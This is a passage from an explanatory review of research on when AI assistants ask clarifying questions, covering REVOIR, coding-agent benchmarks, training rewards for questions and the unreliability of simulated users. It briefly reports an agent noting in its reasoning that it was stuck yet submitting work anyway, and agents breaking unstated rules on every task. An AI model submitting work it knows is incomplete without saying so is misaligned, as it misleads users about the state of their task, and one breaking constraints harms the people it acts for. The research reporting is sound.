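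The other test used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 questions whose correct answer depends on what the person meant. One of the questions is who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several versions. Another language model scored the final answers from 0 to 1.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also built a version of REVOIR that asks questions to gain information rather than to improve the answer. With the smallest model they tested, REVOIR scored 0.55 after 5.6 questions, while the other version asked up to nine and never scored above 0.54. This difference in quality is small, and so is REVOIR's lead over ReAct, a standard method in which the model writes out its reasoning before each step. ReAct scored 0.54 with 3.8 questions, about the same as REVOIR with a similar number of questions. The same model scored 0.49 when it answered without asking.

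REVOIR and ReAct differed more clearly when the simulated user could correct a wrong answer. With corrections available, REVOIR at its most generous cost setting asked an average of 2.6 questions instead of 5.6 and received 1.3 corrections, and the quality of its answers did not fall. ReAct asked more questions than it had without corrections.

More reasoning did not generally lead models to ask more questions. When GPT-5.4-mini used ReAct with reasoning effort set above low, it asked very few questions, and its answers did not consistently improve. Other models showed a similar pattern. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models spend the extra effort on writing a better answer rather than on considering whether they have understood the question.

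With more than minimal reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's direct answers surprisingly beat every method that asked questions. Its answers were long and covered several readings of a question. For the *Miracle on 34th Street* question, it listed the actors from different versions. The scoring didn't penalize length. Covering several readings can be a sensible response to an ambiguous question, but it doesn't work when the assistant has to choose one action, such as which of two flights to Lisbon to book.

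### Questions that are useful only together

REVOIR plans only one question ahead. It estimates what would happen if it asked one question and then acted, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination.

Suppose the direct flight is right only if the user has to arrive by two o'clock and their employer will pay for it. Each condition has an independent 50% chance of being true, so the direct flight has a 25% chance of being right. Booking the cheap flight now yields 7.5 points on average. If the assistant asks about the arrival time and the user says yes, the chance rises to 50%, which still isn't enough to favour the direct flight. Asking only that question therefore doesn't raise the average score, and neither does asking only about the employer. But an assistant that asks one question, and then the other if the answer is yes, will always book the right flight. At 1 point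 per question, it loses 1.5 points on average and ends up with 8.5.

A similar problem may have limited REVOIR in the kitchen. Each question lowered the score by only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference scored 1. Even 22 questions would have lowered it by only about 0.01, but REVOIR stopped after about two. Without examples, it scored 14 to 16 percentage points below the model that knew all the preferences, so it had more to learn. Either it found no single question that would help, or it wrongly estimated how useful the answers would be. It also had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other methods could ask along the way.

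All of REVOIR's results come from simulated users. Human judges checked 89 conversations from the question-answering test and agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of them. But when the simulated user was dissatisfied, the judges agreed in only 8 of 18 cases, so real users might correct the assistant less often.

### What the calculation needs

The calculation works only if the assistant's beliefs are calibrated, meaning it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. Suppose a correct booking scores 10 points, a wrong one scores 0, and asking a question deducts 1. An assistant that is 95% sure but right only 70% of the time will expect the answer to add 0.5 points, so it will not ask. Asking would have gained it 2 points on average after the deduction. The opposite mistake loses less, because an assistant that is 70% sure but right 95% of the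 time will ask needlessly and lose only 0.5 points on average.

Dong and colleagues found that the two models they tested were reasonably well calibrated when guessing animals but less so when diagnosing illnesses, which is worrying because the diagnoses had higher stakes. REVOIR's probabilities come from a language model's scores for how well each intent fits the conversation, and those probabilities may not match how often each intent is correct.

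The assistant also has to consider the right possibilities. In the question-answering test, REVOIR considered five possible intents at a time. If a traveller is going to a funeral and none of the five intents includes that, none of the simulated answers will mention it. The assistant will then undervalue an open question such as "Is there anything else I should know?", because its estimate leaves out the benefit of answers it didn't simulate.

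Assistants rarely know how much a question will burden someone, either. Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question, which they acknowledge is a simplification. In the question-answering test, REVOIR penalizes a message only if the question is longer than 100 words or the answer is longer than 50. Neither method accounts for the several minutes it can take someone to get back to work after a five-second question.

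One solution is to let users decide. LookOut's users could enter their own values for each outcome, or simply set the probabilities at which it should ask and act. The probability a user sets also suggests how much they mind being asked. If a wrong booking scores 0 and a user tells the Lisbon assistant to ask unless it is at least 90% sure, they are in effect deducting about 1 point for a question. The assistant could use this figure to work out when to ask about a more serious decision, although the user may not have chosen 90% so precisely.

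Finally, the assistant has to recognize the stakes. Dong and colleagues set them in their guessing game by making a diagnosis worth ten times as much as an animal, but a user who types "book me a flight to Lisbon on Friday" doesn't state them. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that price matters more, a right booking scores 10 points, and most wrong bookings score 0. If one wrong booking in ten makes the user miss a funeral and scores −200, the average wrong booking scores −20. The user's answer is then worth 1.5 points instead of 0.5, so a question with a 1-point penalty becomes worth asking, even though only one user in 200 would otherwise miss a funeral.

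## Do AI assistants ask when they should, and can they be trained to?

Most assistants respond in whatever way their training has made likely, without first calculating how useful a question would be. Until recently, that meant answering almost every time. Newer agents ask more often, but in tests they still miss many important gaps in the information they are given. Training can make an assistant's questions much more useful, but there is less evidence that it can teach an assistant when to ask and when to stop.

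### Noticing ambiguity and answering anyway

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten language models on 1,000 factual questions from a public dataset, 575 of which the dataset marks as ambiguous. A typical ambiguous question is "Who played Annie?", whose answer depends on whether the person means the 1982, 1999 or 2014 film.

In one test, the ten models judged whether each question was ambiguous, and nine recognised between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. In a second test, where the same models had to answer the questions, seven answered more than 95% of the ambiguous ones, and none asked for clarification on more than 5%. The table shows five of the models.

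| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% | 5.4% |

Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, which makes their recognition of ambiguity less impressive. If GPT-4o had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have asked about 62% of the clear ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, but slightly more often about clear questions than ambiguous ones. So these models needed to judge ambiguity better and to act on that judgment more often.

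When Su and Cardie also gave the models Wikipedia passages related to each question, the models answered more accurately but asked clarifying questions even less often. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked about only 2.4% of the ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treated the passages as a sign that the question had an answer. A travel assistant might make a similar mistake if its search finds a €90 flight and it books the flight without asking what it still needs to know.

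The experiment probably understates how often the models would ask questions in ordinary use, because the researchers told them to answer. The researchers also scored an answer that picks one film the same as an answer that names the actress in each, though the second can serve the user as well as a question would. The ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current assistants.

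### Coding agents with incomplete instructions

Most tests of newer models use coding agents, which can't list every possible answer because they have to write one program. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and created three to five gaps in each. One request was to count "quick" pit stops, without saying how quick. The agents could ask for help at any time, and a language model playing a colleague gave the missing information if the question was about one of the gaps.

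With complete information, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and two other models solved 75–89% of the tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves whether to ask, they solved 4–24%. The drop would be smaller in ordinary work, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could almost never solve by guessing. But the agents asked too little. On the database tasks, they asked about between 14% (GPT-5.3-Codex) and 61% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the gaps in their information, and on the programming tasks no model reached 40%.

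The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 often did, but sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

Many gaps appeared only after the work had begun. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to ask its questions from the description of a database task, without looking at the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that asks questions only at the start will therefore miss some of the most important ones.

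Whether agents ask also depends on what information is missing. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made 48 computer tasks unclear in six ways and ran them with five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The unclear part could be the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the constraints (such as which data the agent may not open).

| Part of the task | Agent asked when it was ambiguous | Agent asked when it was missing |
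|---|---|---|
| Goal | 13.2% | 31.8% |
| Context | 11.7% | 15.6% |
| Constraints | 5.8% | 4.9% |

When the constraints were missing, the agents finished 77.5% of the tasks but broke at least one unstated rule every time. This is a harsh test, because an agent has little reason to ask about a rule that nobody has mentioned. But it shows that missing constraints are dangerous because, unlike a missing goal, they don't stop the work. The assistant can't search for flights if the Lisbon user forgets to name the city, but if the user forgets to say that their employer pays no more than €150, it can buy the €240 ticket without noticing a problem.

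Huang and colleagues ran each model in four harnesses, the programs that supply a model with information and carry out its actions. When tasks were unclear, the models asked in 26.6% of runs in one harness, NullClaw, and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three. How often an assistant asks therefore depends on the harness as well as the model.

### When instructions tell the agent to ask

Current models can ask useful questions when told to. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agents received an incomplete request and had to clarify the important details. They could ask as many questions as they liked, but only before they started writing code. One language model played the client, and another checked the client's replies.

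| Model | Passed without asking | Passed after asking | Passed with complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking closed 62% of the gap for GPT-5.6 Luna and about half of it for GLM-5.3 Flash. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models tested, passed 67% of the tasks after asking. Some of the remaining failures came from poor programming, since the models failed a quarter or more of the tasks even when given complete requirements. The models also misunderstood some of what they had learned. Each model later gave incorrect descriptions of between 2.8% and 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

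Asking doesn't help when the user doesn't know the answer. In an example from *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a shop owner whose checkout keeps timing out asks an agent to add a retry. The payment records show that most of the timed-out orders were charged anyway, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The owner doesn't know this, but the agent could find out by reading the records.

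Incomplete instructions seem to be common in coding. Liu and colleagues examined 100 real coding sessions and found that 56% of the first instructions left out something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project, so an agent does best to look there before asking. In tests built around such omissions, leading models' success rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower than with full instructions. They still did worse when they could submit up to four times and a simulated user reported what had gone wrong.

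### Questions in everyday use

In benchmarks, researchers choose what information is missing. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) instead analyses real work, using about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted it more on harder tasks, but its requests for clarification rose faster and were more frequent than the interruptions.

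Claude itself sorted the reasons for stopping into groups. These were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only 13% of the stops were explicitly about an unclear request, although the agent can also learn what a user prefers by offering a choice between approaches. Users' most common reason for interrupting (32%) was to supply missing technical context or correct something. The agent might have got some of this information earlier by asking.

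These figures show that Claude Code asks more when a task is harder, but they don't show whether it asks at the right moments, because nobody recorded the questions it should have asked and didn't. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary and that product features, such as a mode in which the agent plans before acting, may have affected the numbers. An agent could ask twice as often on hard tasks and still miss most of the gaps in them. The models in Trinh and colleagues' tests missed most of the gaps in the programming tasks.

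As people gain experience with Claude Code, they seem to stop approving each step and instead watch for mistakes to correct. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had reached 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This works fairly well in programming, where a user can test the result and undo a change, but less well for actions that can't be undone, such as buying a non-refundable ticket.

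### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec has included a rule about clarification from the start. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the default behaviours. The wording later became "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", which lets a model state an assumption and act on it instead of asking.

The blogger thezvi lists this rule as a guideline in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Guidelines are the weakest kind of rule in the Spec, and OpenAI says users and developers can override them. A company that builds a booking service on an OpenAI model could therefore tell the model never to ask, and a user could tell it to ask before every purchase.

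The October 2025 version is more specific about agents. OpenAI wants the assistant to consider which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask where appropriate. This resembles a value-of-information calculation, but the rule has no numbers, so the assistant still has to judge how much a wrong assumption would matter.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally and to pay attention to the user's unstated goals and standards. It says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, so Claude should look for ways to avoid the wait, such as asking a question while continuing to work, or making choices that are clear and easy to reverse. It advises more caution before destructive actions, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

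Both companies thus want their models to infer minor details but check with the user about serious matters. But a written rule affects a model only if it appears in the model's instructions or shapes its training. Anthropic reports that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when tasks are ambiguous, but it doesn't describe the training method.

### Why ratings of single replies discourage questions

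Ratings of single replies tend to favour acting over asking. Suppose a rater compares two replies to the Lisbon request, "I've booked the €90 flight" and "Does price or travel time matter more to you?" The booking looks like finished work and the question looks like a delay. The booking also looks correct if the rater likes cheap flights.

The question's benefit comes after the rating, when the user answers and gets the right ticket, so the rater doesn't see it. If most raters choose the booking, the assistant will learn to book without asking. If 70 of 100 users prefer the cheap flight, the assistant will then disappoint the other 30, although its training score looks excellent.

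Su and Cardie also blame training that rewards responses for looking helpful, but their experiment compared finished models and did not test how training had changed them. Having models reason more when they reply doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that it did not generally lead models to ask more questions.

Even if raters were told to reward good questions, they would have to guess which ones are good, because they don't know what the user would reply or what the assistant would do next. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to score a question by what happens after the assistant asks it.

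### Scoring a question by what happens next

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri and colleagues, 2024) is an early method of this kind. A model with hidden preferences plays the user, and the assistant asks it questions. Another model, which knows the preferences, writes an ideal reply. The method measures how likely the assistant is to write that reply after each conversation, and trains the assistant on the conversations that made the reply most likely. If the simulated traveller hates stopovers, the ideal reply recommends the direct flight, and asking about stopovers would raise the likelihood of that reply far more than asking about the colour of the seats.

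Zhang, Knox and Choi changed the ratings so that a clarifying question is judged by the answers it leads to. According to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, they simulated several users who meant different things by the same ambiguous question. Each simulated user answered a possible clarifying question, and the assistant then tried to give each one the answer they wanted. The training favoured the clarifying question that helped most. In the Lisbon example, booking immediately satisfies 70 of 100 users, while asking first could satisfy all of them, so a rating made one turn later would favour asking.

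*CollabLLM* (2025) simulates how the conversation might continue and computes a score that combines the quality of the final result with how efficient and engaging the conversation is. An assistant that reaches a good result in three turns can therefore score higher than one that needs ten. The paper also reports a test with real people on writing tasks.

### Hiding details and rewarding their recovery

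These methods show that an assistant can learn to ask questions from the results they produce, but they don't directly measure how much of the missing information the assistant recovers in a conversation. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* makes this measurable by removing parts of a complete request, so the researchers know exactly what is missing.

They used detailed descriptions that people had written of photographs. The training then worked as follows:

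1. **Split.** A language model divides a description into separate details, each with a yes-or-no check, such as "Is the car red?"
2. **Hide.** A program removes between one and 15 details, with important ones more likely to go, and a model rewrites the rest as a natural request.
3. **Ask.** The assistant, based on the small model Qwen3-8B, asks one question for each hidden detail. A simulated user who has the full description answers, with instructions not to volunteer anything else.
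4. **Score.** The assistant writes its own full description of the picture, and another model checks how many hidden details it contains. The reward is the share recovered.

The assistant had 32 conversations about each request. The program subtracted the group's average score from each conversation's score, then adjusted the assistant to make its behaviour in the above-average conversations more likely. Suppose ten details are missing and the conversations recover four on average. A conversation that recovers seven gets 0.7 − 0.4 = +0.3, and one that recovers two gets −0.2. If the assistant can guess from the request that a car is red, nearly every conversation recovers that detail, so the guess also raises the average and adds almost nothing to the result. The training therefore mainly reinforces questions that uncovered missing details.

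The researchers trained one version with a patient simulated user, which answered every question, and another with an impatient one, which could stop at any point. They then tested both on 78 new descriptions.

| Assistant | Hidden details recovered without asking | Hidden details recovered by asking a patient user |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.8% | 27.7% |
| Trained with the patient user | 13.6% | 78.2% |
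| Trained with the impatient user | 18.2% | 76.4% |

Before training, the assistant asked just as many questions but recovered only about 13 percentage points more than by guessing. After training with the patient user, asking added almost 65 points. Its guesses were no better than before, so the improvement came from the conversation.

Training with impatient users did not make the assistant better at dealing with them. When the simulated user could stop early, the version trained with a patient user recovered slightly more (69.1%) than the version trained with an impatient one (65.9%). The researchers had expected training with an impatient user to teach the assistant to ask its most valuable questions first, but they found no clear sign of this.

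The improvement came with longer conversations. With the same number of questions, the trained versions' questions were 22 to 37 words longer on average and the simulated users' answers were 7 to 10 words longer, which added 190 to 368 words over a whole conversation. The reward counted the details that the assistant recovered but not the words the user had to read and write, so the training did not encourage brevity.

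### Stopping too soon

In another test, the assistant chose when to stop asking questions, up to a limit of twice the number of hidden details. Both trained versions asked too few. Users answered 0.5 to 4.8 fewer questions on average than when the number of questions was fixed, and recovery fell by 7 to 13 points.

This is unsurprising, because the researchers fixed the number of questions during training. The assistant practised choosing what to ask, but its reward never depended on its decision to stop. Even so, the trained versions recovered far more than the untrained model, which rarely asked anything when it had the choice.

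"Too few" here means too few to recover every detail. A real user might not care about the pattern on a curtain, in which case it would be sensible to stop asking early. The researchers estimated how important each detail was but gave all details equal weight in the reward. Unlike REVOIR, which subtracts a penalty for a question before asking it, this training did not penalize questions.

### The trained assistant with real people

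The picture experiment described earlier compared the untrained model with the version trained with the patient user. People answered fewer but wordier questions from the trained version. The researchers preregistered the experiment by publicly recording their plan before they collected data. Each of the 76 participants completed three sessions with each version, for a total of 456 sessions, and an image generator drew a picture from the description from each session.

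A program scored the results by converting descriptions and pictures into lists of numbers and measuring how similar each list was to the original's, with 1 meaning a perfect match in direction. Conversations with the trained assistant raised the written description's score by 0.035 on average, compared with 0.018 for the untrained model. The generated picture's score rose by 0.016 instead of 0.009. The trained assistant's improvements were about twice as large, but all of these changes are small.

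The benefit was clearest when people answered three to five questions. When they answered one or none, the assistants did not differ significantly, which again suggests that the benefit came from the conversation. The trained version also produced fewer tokens (pieces of text), about 2,700 per session instead of 5,600, mainly because it wrote less hidden reasoning before each question.

The study tested how good the assistants' questions were, but not whether training teaches assistants when to ask, because both assistants kept asking until the person stopped them or they reached 15 questions. The researchers compared the trained model only with its untrained version, and a larger model with a good instruction to ask might have done as well. No one rated whether the final pictures were more satisfying.

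The task was also easier for the user than many real ones. Participants could answer any question about the photograph by looking at it, but a traveller who has never thought about what six hours are worth can't look up the answer. It's encouraging that questions learned from a simulated user helped real people at all, although simulated users can give misleading results.

### Training the decision to ask

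Trinh and colleagues tried to train a model to decide when to ask as well as what to ask. They used Qwen3 32B, which is larger than the model in the picture study, on programming and database tasks. The model gained 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. It also received a final reward equal to the share of all gaps it had found.

Suppose a task has four gaps and an agent asks five questions. Three of the questions each find a gap and two are irrelevant, so the agent scores 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 0.75 = 1.45. An agent that asks nothing scores zero, even if it guesses the missing information correctly.

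After training, the model asked about more of the missing details, wasted fewer questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, so it had probably learned something more general than what to ask about in one domain. But each test used only 30 tasks. Every task also lacked several details that the model could not guess, so the results don't show how often the trained model would bother a user whose request was already clear.

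The reward also penalizes irrelevant questions only lightly. In a task with four gaps, a question about a new one earns 0.3 points immediately and 0.25 at the end, while an irrelevant question loses 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward as long as the chance of hitting a gap is above about 15%. A programmer might accept five irrelevant questions for every useful one if a mistake would waste hours of work. Someone booking a flight to Lisbon would probably give up before the useful question arrived. To train an assistant for that person, developers would have to raise the penalty, using a realistic estimate of how much an unnecessary question annoys users.

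## When do simulated users mislead?

A realistic estimate of how much unnecessary questions annoy people has to come from people. Most of the tests of asking described so far used simulated users, which are language models instructed to play a user. Trinh and colleagues also used a language model in training, to play the colleague who answered the questions. In studies published in 2026 that gave people and simulated users the same tasks, the simulated users were more cooperative and polite, so agents often seemed more successful with them.

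### How a simulated user works

Developers use simulated users mainly to save time and money. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) adds that simulated users make large experiments repeatable. Training the picture assistant described earlier took 256 conversations per adjustment and up to 300 adjustments, or as many as 76,800 conversations. Conversations with people typically took about seven minutes, so that many would have taken roughly 9,000 hours.

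A simulated user usually has a hidden goal, a persona and rules for answering. For the Lisbon flight, the goal might be to arrive before two o'clock for no more than €250. The persona might be a hurried traveller who writes short messages, and the rules might forbid inventing facts or volunteering details.

The main comparisons between simulated users and people use *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer service agents with 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. In one task, the simulated user is told to play Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money. The agent can't see these instructions, so it has to learn what she wants by talking to her, while following the shop's rules and using software tools to look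 up and change orders.

When the simulated user signals that the conversation is over, a program compares the shop's database with the one correct result. It also checks that the agent gave any information the customer needed, such as the amount she would save. The task counts as a success only if both are right.

The test can also measure consistency, because it can repeat a task with the same simulated customer. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of completing the same task all eight times in eight attempts was about 25%.

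This scoring requires each task to have a single correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues tested and rewrote the instructions until they found no ambiguity. If an instruction didn't mention how the customer wanted to pay, for example, the simulated user might choose differently each time. With the revised instructions, the simulated customers have a settled preference about everything that affects the outcome, unlike many real travellers.

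### The same tasks with people

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the shop tasks, always with GPT-4o as the agent. To choose the tasks, they ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o playing both parts. They then took three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, ranging from tasks the agent never completed to tasks it always completed.

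This selection made the agent's average success rate with simulated users 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%. The two averages were close only because large errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On the hardest tasks, which the agent had never completed with a simulated user, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks it had completed 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

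To stop such errors from cancelling, Seshadri and colleagues calculated a calibration error:

Calibration error = sum over all levels of (share of people's attempts at that level × size of the gap between success with people and with simulated users)

At these two levels, the gaps are 30.8 and 21.0 percentage points, so the average error is 25.9 points, even though the two averages, 30% and 34.9%, differ by less than five points. Across all six levels, the calibration error for American participants was 15.1 points.

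Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may be due to chance. An agent that succeeds one time in five will fail five attempts in a row about a third of the time, so some of these tasks were probably easier than they looked. Chance is less likely to explain the gap on the tasks at 60%. The agent averaged 68% across all the shop tasks, so allowing for luck should raise its success rate on these tasks, not lower it to 39%.

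The calibration error also varied between groups of people. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34.

| Participants | Calibration error, in points | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| United States, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

Agents succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a statistically significant difference. Differences between countries were not statistically significant. Among people over 55, the dialect gap was wider, at 52.1% and 33.4%, but only 22 people in that age group spoke AAVE. The researchers recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of AAVE, so the study can't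 fully separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

A larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), used all 165 tasks to compare 451 people in the United States with 31 simulated users, each based on a different model. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the users simulated by general-purpose models, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks.

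The simulated users made the agent's work easier. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% contained a polite expression, compared with 15% of people's. In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. A person playing the customer answered the agent's request for details with just a name and postcode, then needed several more exchanges to find the order. GPT-4o wrote full sentences, confirmed exactly what to return and finished in three messages instead of eight.

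After each conversation, people rated the agent. When GPT-5.1 filled in the same survey, it rated the agent higher than people did on almost everything except completing the task. On a three-point scale of how human the agent seemed, GPT-5.1's ratings were 1.11 points higher.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues combined behaviour, task results and ratings into a score from 0 to 100. The best simulated user, based on DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Newer and more capable models were not reliably more realistic.

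The study may even understate the difference. The researchers used a language model to screen out participants who played their part badly, which could have removed some of the least cooperative. The participants were also acting out an assigned task, so they had less reason to get angry or give up than a customer who really wanted a refund.

### Models trained to be helpful

One explanation for these differences is assistant bias. Developers train most language models to be patient, helpful and intent on finishing the task, then use the same models to play customers who may be none of these.

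Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for this bias inside a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B. They had the model reflect on 720 real conversations, once from the user's side and once from the assistant's, and recorded its activations, the numbers it calculates while processing text. Subtracting the average for the assistant's side from the average for the user's side gave a direction in the activations that separates the two roles. This direction pointed away from most of the traits associated with assistants, such as being accommodating and cooperative.

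Adding this direction to the model's activations while it wrote made its messages shorter and more casual. It also raised their score for resembling a real user's messages from 1.51 to 3.76 on a five-point scale. Subtracting the direction instead lowered the score to 1.05, which is good evidence that the direction affects how the model plays its role.

The adjustment did not make the model good at predicting when people give up. The researchers showed the model 735 real conversations of eight exchanges each, and after every exchange it predicted whether the user would stop. With the strongest adjustment, it predicted an early exit in 67% of the conversations, up from 48%. But at every setting it identified the right moment in at most 5.9% of them, while picking one of the eight exchanges at random would be right 12.5% of the time. In simulated maths lessons, the adjustment also exaggerated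 the behaviour the model had been told to show, and could hide differences between individual students.

Telling simulated users to behave more realistically has also had mixed results. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and get frustrated after errors. It became less polite and revealed less at the start, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. In *AutoSim* (2026), a model playing someone using a search system averaged 37.5 words per message, while real users averaged 12.8. Changing the model's instructions altered averages like these, but a program could still easily distinguish its conversations from real ones.

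Another approach is to train a model on what users write instead of what assistants write. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) did this with UserLM-8b and found that assistants performed worse with the more realistic user. However, UserLM-8b scored 62.0 in Zhou, Sun and colleagues' comparison, well below GPT-4o's 71.2, and UserLM-8b sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. An agent may therefore do badly with a simulated user because the simulation is realistic or because it is broken, and the success rate alone doesn't show which.

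### Customers who never walk away

When researchers assign the customer's goal, the person or model playing the customer can't decide that it isn't worth pursuing. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) avoided this problem by using 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. At several points in a conversation, a model read the conversation so far and wrote the customer's next message. Another model then classified the real and simulated messages in the same way.

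The simulated messages closely matched the real ones from customers who eventually bought. Among customers who didn't buy, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, but only 13.5% of the simulated ones did. The customer seemed to be weighing up the purchase in 40.1% of the simulated messages, compared with 21.9% of the real ones. Where a real customer said "not now" and stopped replying, the simulated one tended to ask about the price.

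Telling the model that it could lose interest reduced the average error but hardly helped it predict which customers would lose interest. Instead, the instruction made the model too reluctant when it played customers who eventually bought. Sales conversations differ from requests to an assistant, but a traveller who is asked four questions can also close the app, and a test with a simulated traveller may miss this.

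### Disagreeing for different reasons

Simulated users don't always agree too much. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) had models write the user's next message in real conversations where a chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. The table shows how often real users and a simulated user based on GPT-6 Luna replied by disputing what the chatbot had said or insisting on the user's view.

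| What the chatbot did | Real users | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user's view | 20.5% | 27.1% |
| Endorsed the user's view | 8.2% | 27.1% |

Real users objected mainly when the chatbot disagreed with them, whereas the simulated user objected mainly when the chatbot was wrong. When the chatbot agreed with the user, the simulated user objected to 16% of the replies that another model judged correct and 58% of those it judged incorrect, compared with 7% and 12% for real users. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but the simulated user explained why it was mistaken, even though it was supposed to play the person who believed it.

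The size of the difference between the simulated user and real people is uncertain. Language models did all the classifying, and many of the simulated user's replies to a challenge said that the chatbot had misunderstood the request. Counting all of those as disagreement would remove the overall difference. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 reacted to challenges much as people did, but they objected far too often, after up to half of all challenges. Huang concludes that researchers need to check each simulated user separately.

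If simulated users notice mistakes that people would miss, assistants that act first and wait to be corrected will look safer than they are. With the numbers from the earlier Lisbon booking, acting first was better only if users noticed at least 74% of wrong bookings. A simulated user whose instructions say "direct flight" can check every ticket against them, so it may reach 74% even if most real travellers would not.

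### Groups that all sound alike

Researchers also use language models in place of people in surveys and product tests, often by telling the model to answer as a member of a particular group. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 identities, such as Black women, Generation Z and people with impaired vision.

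For some groups, the models' answers were closer to outsiders' imitations of members than to what members said about themselves. When GPT-4 played a person with impaired vision giving views on immigration, it talked about being unable to see the crowds at the border. The researchers think this happens because online text rarely identifies its author's background. When a text does mention a group, someone outside the group may well have written it.

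The models also gave less varied answers than people did, which the researchers call flattening. The researchers collected 100 answers for each question and identity and sorted them into five categories. The two GPT models typically covered only three. Training rewards a model for predicting the most likely text, so unusual views tend to disappear. Increasing the randomness of GPT-4's answers didn't solve the problem, because the text became incoherent before the answers were as varied in meaning as people's. Using names typical of a group instead of naming the group made the answers for Black men and women more realistic in most cases.

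These models date from 2023, and newer ones may do better. But the digital twins described earlier also tended towards typical answers when they knew little about a person. If a developer creates 100 simulated travellers by changing only their age and nationality, those in the same group may all behave like one typical traveller. If none of the simulated students gets ill on long journeys, for example, the developer would not find out that the assistant should ask about travel sickness.

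### Why questions look too useful

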